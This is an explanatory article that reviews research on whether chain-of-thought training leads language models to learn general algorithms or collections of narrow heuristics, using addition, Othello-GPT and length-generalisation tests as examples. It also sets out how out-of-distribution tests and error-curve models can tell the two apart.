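# Whether chain-of-thought training teaches models general algorithms or bags of heuristics, and how to test it

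## The question and the background it needs

A language model can answer 478 + 356 by writing 834 immediately, or it can write out the working first: "8 + 6 is 14, so write 4 and carry 1; 7 + 5 + 1 is 13, so write 3 and carry 1; 4 + 3 + 1 is 8; the answer is 834." Researchers call this written working a chain of thought, or a trace for short. Chain-of-thought training is any training in which a model learns to write a trace before its final answer.

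When a model adds two numbers and answers 834, we can't tell from the answer alone how it got there. It may have used column addition, an algorithm that works for numbers of any length, or it may have combined many narrow rules, called heuristics, that together happen to cover the sums in its training data. The question is whether training a model to write chain-of-thought traces shifts it from narrow rules towards the general algorithm, and which tests could be used to distinguish the two.

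Researchers have not settled whether chain-of-thought training teaches models general algorithms or bags of heuristics. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) gave a model the same addition problems with and without written steps, and writes that both views have proponents and the truth is probably a mix. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) treat the two as ends of a spectrum. They place a model nearer the step-by-step end when each new piece of text depends on only a little of the text before it.

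Whether a model has learned a general algorithm or a bag of heuristics determines how far its success on tested cases can be relied on for untested ones. A thousand correct sums are good evidence about longer sums if the model runs column addition, but if it uses narrow rules, they are evidence only about similar sums.

### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, parts of words or groups of digits. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits the text into tokens, and the way it splits numbers affects how well the model does arithmetic. According to *Tokenization counts* (2024), LLaMA and PaLM take numbers one digit at a time, so 478 is three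 tokens, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a separate token for every number of up to three digits, so 478 is one. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that GPT-5, whose tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how the network then processes the tokens. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds to each position's vector a weighted mix of information from that position and the ones before it. A small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. The model appends that token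 to the text and runs again on the longer text.

A model has a fixed number of layers, so it uses the same number to produce the next token whether it is adding three-digit or thirty-digit numbers. The longer sum gets more total computation because it has more positions, but each layer processes those positions in parallel, so the number of operations that can run in sequence stays the same. This makes carrying difficult, since the hundreds column may depend on the tens and the tens on the units. Carrying is even harder because the model has to write the hundreds digit first, while the carries start from the units.

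A model can often add correctly without tracking every carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied three-digit sums in three open models. Two of them, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, write one digit at a time, and their performance fits a rule that uses only the current column and the one to its right. In 478 + 356, the first digit must be 8 because the tens digits add up to 12 and produce a carry whatever the units are. In 478 + 326, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units, which the rule leaves out when predicting the first digit. The rule then gives 7 or 8 with equal chance.

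Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to Gemma's 97.1% and not far from Mistral's 94.6%. Their calculation treats the nineteen possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, one pair in ten sums to 9, which lowers the rule's expected accuracy to 95%, so the averages match less closely than they seem to. Both models did badly on sums whose tens digits add up to 9 and well on the rest, which is better evidence for the rule than the averages are.

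A trace changes the arrangement because the model's own output becomes part of its input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write f for the function that the network computes from a text to the next token, and a dot for appending. Starting from a prompt x, the text then grows as follows:

f⁰(x) = x, and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)).

Once the model has written "carry 1", it can read the 1 back and use all its layers again for the next column. Merrill and Sabharwal compare each written token to the memory that a recurrent network passes from step to step. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that the network's depth limits how many operations it can perform in sequence without a trace, and that writing T steps can raise this number to T.

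The state is the information a step needs from the steps before it. In column addition the state is small and consists of the current carry, the place reached in the sum and the digits written so far. Writing the state down also makes the model choose a definite symbol, which stops small numerical errors inside the network from building up, but a wrong symbol stays in the text. Nadgir and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to solve equations and found that frequent written states raised its accuracy but also made it more likely to carry an error from one state into later steps.

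### Prompting, imitation and reward

Research on language models introduced traces in two ways, through training and through prompting. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained transformers to write the steps of long addition, including each digit and carry, in what they called a scratchpad. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got traces from large models with no further training, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt.

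Prompting does not change the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a prompted trace improves the answer, the network could already use the steps. Experiments on prompting therefore provide little evidence about what chain-of-thought training does.

In supervised training on given traces, the trainer chooses the procedure by supplying the reasoning steps as well as the answer, and the model learns to reproduce both token by token. A model trained on a hundred thousand sums worked by column addition is shown the algorithm in every example, but it may still learn to imitate the form of the steps without learning the rule that connects them. Researchers usually compare such a model with a direct-answer model, which trains on the same problems but learns to give only the answer.

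Reinforcement learning on final answers does not specify how the model should reach them. The model writes a trace and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained R1-Zero this way, with sixteen attempts at each question. The reward depended on the correctness of the answer and the format of the response, but not on the steps. Training therefore reinforces any trace that ends in the right answer, whether it used a sound method or a lucky shortcut.

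In practice, developers mix the methods. DeepSeek-AI's follow-up model, R1, was first trained on thousands of example traces, then went through reinforcement learning, more supervised training and another round of reinforcement learning. Models with this kind of training are called reasoning models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* dates them from OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and describes them as automating the earlier prompting trick.

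The mixture of training methods makes it hard to tell which one made the traces useful. Dalton compared three successive versions of one open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct: after supervised training, after training on preferences between answers, and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. On sums of two, four and six digits, among problems where the model finished its response, only the last version did significantly better with a trace than without one, by 6.2 percentage points. But its gain was not significantly larger than the supervised version's, so this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning made the traces useful.

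### Inside and outside the training distribution

A training distribution is the set of possible training examples and the probability of drawing each one. A test is in-distribution if its problems are drawn from this distribution, even if none of them appeared in training, and out-of-distribution if they are drawn from a different one.

The scratchpad experiment included both in-distribution and out-of-distribution problems. Nye and colleagues trained their models to add numbers of one to eight digits, so 478 + 356 would be in-distribution whether or not that exact pair had appeared in training. Sums of nine- and ten-digit numbers were the out-of-distribution test. The direct-answer models failed completely on these longer sums, while the models that wrote traces did better on them as model size increased.

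A test can differ from the training data in task or format as well as length, a distinction Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) draw in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* Suppose a model has learned three-digit sums and three-digit subtractions separately. A problem that chains the two shifts the task, a sum of six-digit numbers shifts the length, and "four hundred and seventy-eight plus three hundred and fifty-six" shifts the format.

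Zhao and colleagues measure the gap between the training and test distributions by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of cases. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no case in common. If a model is trained on sums of one to eight digits, tests on nine-digit and ninety-digit sums are both at distance 1, so the measure does not distinguish a test just outside the training range from one much further out.

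Outsiders usually cannot tell what is in a large commercial model's training distribution. Dalton chose Olmo-3 partly because its developers publish its training history, and found little exact overlap between the four- and six-digit test sums and the public data from the later stages of training. That check could not rule out that the model had seen the sums in its earlier training on general text. Much of the clearest evidence therefore comes from small models that researchers train from scratch, where they know every example.

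Even a clean out-of-distribution test covers only a finite number of cases. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies an argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke to this problem. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their correct sums fit addition, but they fit equally well an invented operation, "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Testing a model on longer sums rules out only the versions of quus that differ from addition within the tested range.

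### Representing, finding and executing an algorithm

Claims that transformers can or cannot add often conflate three questions: whether any setting of the network's weights would carry out the algorithm, whether training produces such a setting, and whether the trained model then carries out the algorithm reliably, step after step.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) warns against confusing expressibility, whether suitable weights exist, with learnability, whether standard training can find them. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), Ye, Fu and colleagues show how wide the gap can be. The task is to determine which points in a network of links can reach each other. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve it whenever no two connected points are more than 3ᴸ links apart, or nine links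 for two layers.

Ye and colleagues then trained ordinary two-layer transformers, without traces, on random graphs of twenty points. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, they got almost none entirely right, although no path in those graphs is longer than nine links. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to training graphs with paths too long for the network to handle, which favor a heuristic of guessing from how many links each point has. When they removed those graphs from training, both the simplified and the ordinary transformers learned the algorithm. So a model can fail outside its training distribution even if its architecture is capable of the task, and a proof that suitable weights exist does not show that a given model has them.

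Execution is a separate matter. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, stresses in Quanta Magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably, whatever one calls the process. Small error rates compound over many steps. If each step goes wrong independently with probability p, a model gets an n-step problem right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that gets 999 steps in 1,000 right will finish a hundred-step problem about 90% of the time and a thousand-step problem about 37% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that many failures on lengthened versions of simple tasks are execution errors by models that can do the reasoning. It also found that accuracy per step drops as the number of steps grows, so the real decline is steeper than under the formula.

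Telling a slip from a missing algorithm is harder than the formula suggests. Bie and colleagues asked leading 2025 models to add numbers of up to a hundred digits and told them to write only the answer. For every model that did not run code, accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were carrying errors in borderline columns, where it carried when the total was 9 or failed to carry when the total was 10. Across models, these errors looked largely like independent random slips, which is consistent with a sound procedure executed imperfectly. But every column where the one-column lookahead rule amounts to a random guess is also a borderline column, and repeated random guesses produce independent errors too.

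## What counts as an algorithm and what as a bag of heuristics

A model could get every three-digit sum right without following any rule, by memorising a table of answers. If 7 counts as 007, there are 1,000 three-digit numbers, so the table would need 1,000,000 entries, one for each pair. A table for six-digit numbers would need a trillion. The three-digit table would not contain the answer to any sum involving a four-digit number.

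An algorithm is a procedure with one finite description that gives the right answer for inputs of every size. Column addition is an algorithm because the same 200 cases work for numbers of any length. Each step takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 combinations, and each combination determines the digit to write and the carry to pass on. A child who has memorised that 8 + 6 is 14 is still doing column addition, so finding memorised facts in a model does not rule out an algorithm.

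A heuristic is a simple rule that is right, or usually right, on a limited region of inputs. Three of them are enough for 478 + 356:

- If the first number is in the 470s and the second in the 350s, the answer is between 820 and 838.
- If the numbers end in 8 and 6, the answer ends in 4.
- If the numbers are in the 470s and 350s and both end in 5 or more, the answer is at least 830.

The range and the last digit leave 824 and 834 as possible answers, and the lower limit of 830 rules out 824. That limit does not apply to 479 + 351, because 351 ends in 1. The range and the last digit leave 820 and 830 for this sum, so the model needs another rule. A bag of heuristics is a large collection of such rules, and no short description generates them all. The model adds up the rules' outputs or treats them as votes.

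A shortcut gives correct answers on the training range without following the step-by-step procedure, and it fails outside that range. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B seem to look one column to the right for a carry. A model that looked three columns to the right, and assumed that no carry came from further away, would get every three-digit sum right. But in 1,234 + 8,766, the tens, hundreds and thousands each add up to 9, so the leading 1 of the answer depends on the units, four columns away. The model would write 0000 instead of 10,000. The rule fails on about one in 2,200 four-digit sums with random digits, so a test of a thousand such sums would usually miss the error. It is about as easy to state as column addition, so having a short description does not make a rule an algorithm.

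### How short the description has to be

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, defines an algorithm as a finite graph. Its points are the stages of the procedure, and its arrows are labelled with operations on data. A program implements the algorithm if it follows the graph and fills in each operation with working code.

On this definition, one program can implement several algorithms. Seiller's example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two given numbers. One version takes remainders without specifying how, and another finds each remainder by repeated subtraction. Any program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, but a program that finds remainders another way implements only the remainder version. Similarly, "work from right to left, write a digit and pass on the carry" doesn't specify how a model gets each digit.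 Two models could both run column addition even if one looks up the 200 cases and the other computes them.

Neural networks cause a problem for the definition. A network's full list of weights is also a finite description of what it computes, so every network would count as an algorithm. Seiller therefore adds a condition of succinctness. A program P has a succinct algorithm A if

size(A) ≤ f(size(P)),

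where f(n) becomes a vanishing fraction of n as n grows. Seiller leaves the choice of f open. If f were the square root, a program of 25 million symbols would need an algorithm of at most 5,000.

Seiller then shows that the proportion of programs of size n with a succinct algorithm tends to zero as n grows, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long programs. This argument is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. By the same reasoning, a large network with arbitrary weights almost certainly has no succinct algorithm. Trained networks don't have arbitrary weights, so we can't infer from this result how often training finds an algorithm. But a network's size and complexity are no reason to presume that it has a succinct algorithm.

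### An adder that looks like a bag of heuristics

We can call a set of rules a bag of heuristics only if we know that no short description generates them. Inspecting the rules one at a time may not reveal whether such a description exists, as a standard circuit for addition shows.

Column addition passes the carry along one column at a time. A constant-depth adder works out all the carries at once. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Let gᵢ be true if the digits in column i add up to 10 or more, so that the column produces a carry by itself. Let pᵢ be true if they add up to 9, so that the column passes on any carry it receives. The carry into column i is then

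cᵢ = gᵢ₋₁ or (pᵢ₋₁ and gᵢ₋₂) or … or (pᵢ₋₁ and … and p₁ and g₀).

In 478 + 326, the units produce a carry and the tens pass it on, so the check "p₁ and g₀" puts a carry into the hundreds. The checks do not depend on each other, so they can all run at the same time. Going from three columns to thirty increases the number of checks from 6 to 465, but the number of stages in the circuit stays the same if one gate can take any number of inputs.

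A researcher who examined the thirty-column adder part by part would find hundreds of local checks. One part responds when column 4 produces a carry and columns 5 to 9 all add up to 9. Another does the same for columns 11 and 12. The one-line formula above generates all of these checks, for every length, even though they look unrelated. The only visible difference from most heuristics is that none of them is ever wrong.

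A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every size takes a family of circuits, one for each size. Circuit theorists call a family uniform if a single program, given n, writes out the nth circuit. Without this requirement, a family can solve problems that no algorithm can, such as the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose we number all programs and let the nth circuit output the right answer for program n. Each circuit is trivial because it always gives the same answer, but no program could write out the whole family.

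One reader applied this idea to neural networks in an online discussion of the Othello-GPT network, described below, and proposed that an algorithm is "a finite description of a fast parallel circuit for every size". On this view, local checks running in parallel count as an algorithm if a short description generates them.

Transformers satisfy part of this definition automatically. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so one set of weights provides a circuit for every input length up to the model's limit. This holds even for a model that fails on every sum longer than its training examples. The definition therefore separates algorithms from other solutions only if it also requires the circuits to be correct at every input length and the description to be much shorter than the weights.

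### Othello-GPT

Othello is played on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT is a transformer with 8 layers and 25 million parameters. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares, and was not given the board or the rules. It predicts the next move from the moves so far, and its top choice is illegal about 0.01% of the time.

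*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research on Othello-GPT. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, can recover the owner of each square with more than 99% accuracy from the end of the fourth layer onwards. Editing this internal representation of the board changes the moves the network predicts. Othello-GPT thus seems to work out the board first and then the legal moves. In 2024 Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager tried to find out how it does each step.

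For legal moves, they started from the 1,036 patterns that make a move legal. Each pattern is an empty square followed in a straight line by one or more opposing discs and then a disc of the player's own. They treated each neuron as a detector of patterns and scored it by F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector and high only if the neuron fires on nearly all the boards that contain the pattern and almost no others. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 that each served a single move matched 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 above 0.99. When the researchers accepted all neurons with an F1 above 0.9, the figure rose to 90.6%.

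The internal board also seems to depend on local rules. A case study from the project, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, describes a rule that shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if A4 is played and B4 and C4 are not blank. The rule doesn't depend on who owns B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct the board. Other neurons respond mostly to the move number, which is useful because corners and edges are rarely playable early in a game.

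Lin and her co-authors thought Othello-GPT had most likely learned a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it had also learned a succinct algorithm. They added that heuristics would explain why a network with thousands of rules still makes mistakes that a simple Othello program would not.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports larger errors by adding up the probability that the network gives to all illegal moves, instead of counting only its top choice. This total grows with the move number and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Rules that are only usually right would produce this pattern as discs repeatedly change colour, but so would an exact procedure that needs more steps than the network has layers.

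Readers of the 2024 study made two objections to the bag-of-heuristics interpretation. One was that a short procedure may generate all the local rules, as one does for the checks in the adder. An ordinary program for finding legal moves is a few nested loops, but a processor running it performs a long series of local checks. A short procedure certainly generates the 1,036 patterns. Counting every combination of a square, one of the eight directions, and a line of opposing discs that leaves room on the board for a closing disc gives exactly 1,036.

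But that regularity is a property of the game, and the network may not have it. A network that applied one scheme to every square and direction should have detectors for all the patterns, but the strict test found no detectors for about a quarter of them. Groups of neurons may handle those patterns, and a search through single neurons would not find such groups.

Later work suggests that the local rules are real but only part of the mechanism. Singh and colleagues, who include two of the 2024 authors, fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. The researchers then switched off the neurons that matched one pattern. Outside the centre of the board, when that pattern made a move legal, the move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of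 cases, compared with 8% when a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons therefore matter for their own patterns, but in most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues infer that their account is missing other mechanisms.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) describes a candidate mechanism that is more regular than a bag of rules. Maar found that attention copies each disc's colour from earlier moves as a weighted average, with more weight on recent moves and on moves at which the disc changed colour. This description agreed with the real attention output on 82% of occupied squares.

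Maar also tested whether neurons that follow individual rules determine which discs change colour. For each move, Maar kept only the neurons matched to the rules that applied and set the others to their average activity. In most layers, this predicted the changes no better than setting every neuron to its average. Maar calls this only mild evidence against the bag-of-heuristics interpretation, because the test covered one specific set of rules and may have contained a bug.

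The other objection was that Othello-GPT has only 8 layers, while the obvious procedure, updating the board after every move, takes up to 60 updates in sequence. The network cannot simply reuse the finished board from the previous move, because that board is complete only in a late layer and the update for the current move requires it in an early one. It has to work with partly computed boards, so rules that are probably right may be close to the best it can do.

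This objection explains why the network does not update the board move by move, but an exact method might still fit in 8 layers. Carrying in addition also looks sequential, and the constant-depth adder does it exactly. The reader who raised the objection had not found a similar method for Othello.

The depth objection also limits what we can infer from Othello-GPT about chain-of-thought training. The network never writes down the board. If it wrote out the board after each move, it could read the last board back and would need to make only one update at a time, as in addition with written carries. Evidence that Othello-GPT uses a bag of heuristics therefore applies to models that do not write traces.

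### The view that heuristics are all there is

Some people think the contrast is mistaken because everything a network does consists of heuristics. The essay *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is* (2024) defines a heuristic as a local, simple and interpretable function learned from the training data. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. On this view, networks can still generalise by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training, and any search or planning they do is also made of heuristics. Part of the evidence is that some neurons in language models respond when the answer to a subtraction lies in a certain range, such as 150 to 180.

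The author admits that some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable, because one can break down almost any computation into simple functions if the bag is large enough. Column addition, for example, consists of 200 simple rules applied one after another. The author answers that the hypothesis also predicts that people will be able to understand the pieces, which could turn out to be false.

A commenter objected that the prediction does not follow from the hypothesis, since a computer as a whole is hard to understand even though each of its logic gates is easy to understand. The commenter suggested limits that would make the hypothesis testable. For example, each heuristic might depend on fewer than five heuristics below it and influence fewer than five above it, pass on at most 30 bits of information, and make sense without reference to more than four others in its layer. The author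 agreed that such limits would make the hypothesis stronger, but wanted more experiments before committing to any.

The essay also notes that simple heuristics are easier to find than complex structures, so researchers will find more of them whatever the network is doing. This problem applies to Othello-GPT too. Researchers searched it for neurons that match single patterns, so they were bound to find local rules if there were any, and could have missed a method spread over many neurons.

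Part of the disagreement is about words. When another commenter cited a study of shift ciphers as evidence that language models have a general procedure, the author replied that a set of heuristics, each moving a letter by one place, could produce the same result, but granted that such a set might count as an algorithm under the commenter's definition. If "heuristic" covers any simple part, a network can consist entirely of heuristics and still run an algorithm, as the constant-depth adder does. The claim that a model has only a bag of heuristics is informative when it also means that no short procedure generates the rules. It then predicts that the model will fail on inputs the rules do not cover.

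### A working criterion

A model runs an algorithm for a task if a single description, much shorter than its weights, gives the right answer for inputs of every size and accurately explains how the model gets its answers. The million-row table fails because it is too long and stops at three digits. The three-column lookahead rule is short but fails on longer sums. A model might also write out perfect column addition but take its final answer from somewhere else, in which case the written procedure is short and correct but isn't the one the model uses.

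When a task comes in only one size, researchers have to test models on unusual inputs instead of larger ones. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and others on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal moves, it produced mostly invalid games. It also treated the same board differently depending on the moves that had led to it. A model that does either of these things is not tracking the game by its rules, even if its predictions on ordinary games are accurate.

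Each part of the criterion is a matter of degree. How short a description must be depends on the choice of f, and no one has shown which choice is right for neural networks. No real model can take inputs of unlimited length, and even one that follows the right procedure will sometimes make mistakes. The description may also fit only part of what the model does. For example, a model could use an algorithm to compute the last digit of a sum exactly and a lookahead heuristic to estimate the first. Seiller suggests defining a distance between programs and algorithms, so that a program could be said to converge towards an algorithm, but leaves this to future work.

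## What out-of-distribution tests can and cannot show

An algorithm has to work for inputs of every size, but researchers can test only some sizes. They give a model problems that differ from its training problems in a known way and compare its accuracy with what each hypothesis predicts. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) calls tests on longer inputs "a sharp probe" of whether a transformer has learned an algorithm or a shortcut tied to one length. It also notes that the results depend heavily on how the network encodes positions, so a model can fail for reasons other than the method it has learned.

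### Six ways to change the problems

The most common test uses longer inputs. Suppose a model trained on sums of up to 40 digits is given sums of 100 digits. It should still make few mistakes if it runs column addition, since only the number of columns has changed, but it should fail if it has separate rules for particular columns, since it has none for column 41. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, ran this test on ten models that differed only in their starting weights. The best one got more than 98% of the 100-digit sums right.

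A problem can also need more steps without being any longer. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to evaluate expressions built from functions, some of which call themselves. A function that adds up the whole numbers from n down to 1 needs more calls for 9 than for 2, although both problems are the same length. An algorithm can handle the extra calls by repeating its step, but rules that link certain kinds of expression to certain answers should fail once the number of calls exceeds anything in training.

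Some tests combine familiar parts in new ways while keeping problems the same length as in training. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but held out the 441 sums in which both numbers lie between 40 and 60. The model saw 47 and 52 in training, but never in the same sum. This should not affect a model that adds column by column, but a model that relies on similar sums loses the examples it needs. Accuracy fell sharply on the held-out sums, and Hu and colleagues report the same dependence on nearby cases in models that wrote out their steps. Other experiments hold out combinations of operations on letters.

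Tests with unseen symbols check whether a model's rule applies to any symbol or only to particular ones. For example, a model that has learned to reverse lists of the letters a to t might be tested on lists of the letters u to z. A general procedure for reversing would work on the new lists, while rules about particular letters would not. But a network has no useful vector for a token that never appeared in training, so even a model with the right procedure might fail. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the symbols and swapping their roles. When training had tied each symbol to one role, models with a vocabulary of 100 symbols failed after the swap, while models with a larger vocabulary passed.

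An answer can be rarer without being harder to compute. A program that decodes a cipher handles "mariner" and "xcbrouw" equally well, but a model that relies on which words are common will do better on "mariner". Such a gap is weaker evidence against an algorithm than it seems, because a model might follow the right procedure with some noise and, when two letters are nearly tied, choose the one that makes a familiar word.

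The last kind of shift changes the format. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) takes programming problems that a model has trained on and either asks for the solution in another programming language or rewrites the story around the same task. A model with a general method should still succeed if it recognises the task, while a model that relies on rules tied to the original wording should fail on the rewritten story.

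### From failure to "no algorithm"

Suppose a model fails on 100-digit sums. To conclude that it has no algorithm for addition, we need four further premises:

1. The model learned the task within its training range.
2. It could tell what the new problems asked for and how to write the answer.
3. Its network could handle the new inputs, including positions it had never met.
4. A model running the algorithm would not have failed this often through slips.

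Parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, shows why the first premise matters. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found that their transformers could not fit the training data for parity, and they attribute this to an obstacle in training. Such a model will also fail on longer strings, but we can't infer from that failure whether it had learned a shortcut.

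The second premise can fail when the format changes. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, models trained on given solutions often produced code that would not compile when they had to switch programming languages. In those cases the model failed to write the new language correctly, but it may still have learned how to solve the problem.

The third premise is often the weakest in tests of length. Some models learn a separate vector for each position, so if training inputs stop at position 40, the vector for position 41 is untrained. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) compares this method with rotary encoding, which represents the distance between tokens, using the same single attention head for both. The head stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths with rotary encoding, but fell almost to chance at the first unseen length with learned vectors.

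Transformers with rotary encoding can still do poorly beyond the training length, as they did in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026). ALiBi, which weakens attention as distance grows, did best there in most settings. Altabaa and colleagues tried nine encoding schemes and found that different tasks need different ones. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) proposes drawing position labels at random from a wide range during training, so that longer test inputs don't contain labels the model has never seen.

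Errors can show which part of a procedure failed. When Zhou and colleagues trained models on ten-digit sums and tested them on eleven digits, the models often picked digits next to the ones they should have added. It helped to label matching digits with the same letter, writing 42 + 39 as a4b2 + a3b9. Without the labels, no encoding they tried generalised to longer sums. A model that picks the wrong digits does not have the whole algorithm, since finding the right digits is part of it. But it may have learned how to add a column and pass on the carry, which a score of right or wrong would not show.

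Longer inputs also differ from shorter ones in content. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers to sort 16 different numbers from a fixed range. All the models learned to sort random lists of that length perfectly. Some could also sort much longer lists and others could not, depending on their starting weights. The models that failed on long lists also failed on short lists of consecutive numbers, such as 31 to 46 in random order. Consecutive numbers are rare in a random list of 16 but common in much longer lists, which use more of the range. A test at the training length could therefore have shown that these models lacked a general method.

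A model may also fail because the text exceeds its maximum input length, and accuracy can fall well before that limit. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. To separate the effects of long text and earlier mistakes, they replaced the models' earlier totals with correct ones. Accuracy was still lower at the hundredth turn than at the first. When they inserted wrong totals instead, accuracy fell further, except in models trained to reason before answering.

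### Slips and the shape of the error curve

The fourth premise requires an estimate of how many slips to expect. Slips compound, so if p now stands for per-step accuracy, the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps were right, a model gets all T steps right with probability pᵀ. If p is 0.99, that is 90% at ten steps, 61% at fifty and 37% at a hundred. Setting pᵀ equal to a target success rate s and solving for T gives

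T = ln s / ln p.

A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.99 has a 50% chance of getting 69 steps in a row right, and raising the accuracy to 0.999 extends this to 693 steps. This calculation assumes that per-step accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake.

On this account, accuracy falls by the same proportion with each added step, whether or not the model was trained on problems of that length. A shortcut that works only within the training range should instead produce high accuracy up to the edge of that range and a sudden drop beyond it.

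Yang and colleagues found such a drop. Their model learned from written traces of up to 595 tokens, and its accuracy on new problems was as follows:

| Trace length, as a multiple of the training limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% |

If each token were as likely to be wrong as it is inside the training range, accuracy at one and a half times the limit would still be about 99%, so a constant rate of random errors cannot explain the drop. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to shortcuts that use irrelevant parts of the trace, such as copying an earlier value that happened to equal the answer in training.

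A comparison model of the same design was trained to work from only the current subproblem. It got 99.3% right in both of the first two ranges beyond the limit, so the problems themselves had not become much harder. But its inputs were also much shorter, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of shortcuts from trouble with unseen positions.

Slips can also produce a curve that looks more like a collapse. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that pᵀ fits the accuracy of large models poorly. They propose that small errors in attention build up along the text, and that the model writes a wrong token only when the total error crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and q, the number of directions in which the error can point. When q is 2, it reduces to

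accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²)),

where c is the length of the problem. If we set both formulas to give 50% at length 100, they compare as follows:

| Length | Constant per-step accuracy | Threshold model, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested the threshold model on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The threshold model fitted well in most cases, including some where the prompt spelled out the algorithm, such as a version of the disputed Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In those cases, failure to find the algorithm cannot explain the language models' errors.

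The one exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where its errors were too erratic for the formula to fit. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for different lengths. When they gave it a fixed procedure for handling the digits and avoided the word "addition", the formula fitted again. This is some evidence that a model can execute an algorithm it is given but not use one consistently when it isn't given one. A good fit elsewhere is weaker evidence, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can match many kinds of decline.

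A plateau followed by a steep fall is therefore compatible with both hypotheses. Training a second model with a higher length limit can show whether the fall moves with the limit. If it doesn't, accumulated noise is the more likely cause. If it does, the cause may be a shortcut or untrained positions, and changing the position encoding can help distinguish them. The shape of the fall also depends on the network design. In *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, two related networks with a separate memory were nearly perfect just past their training range. At greater lengths, many runs of one collapsed to zero, while the other declined gradually.

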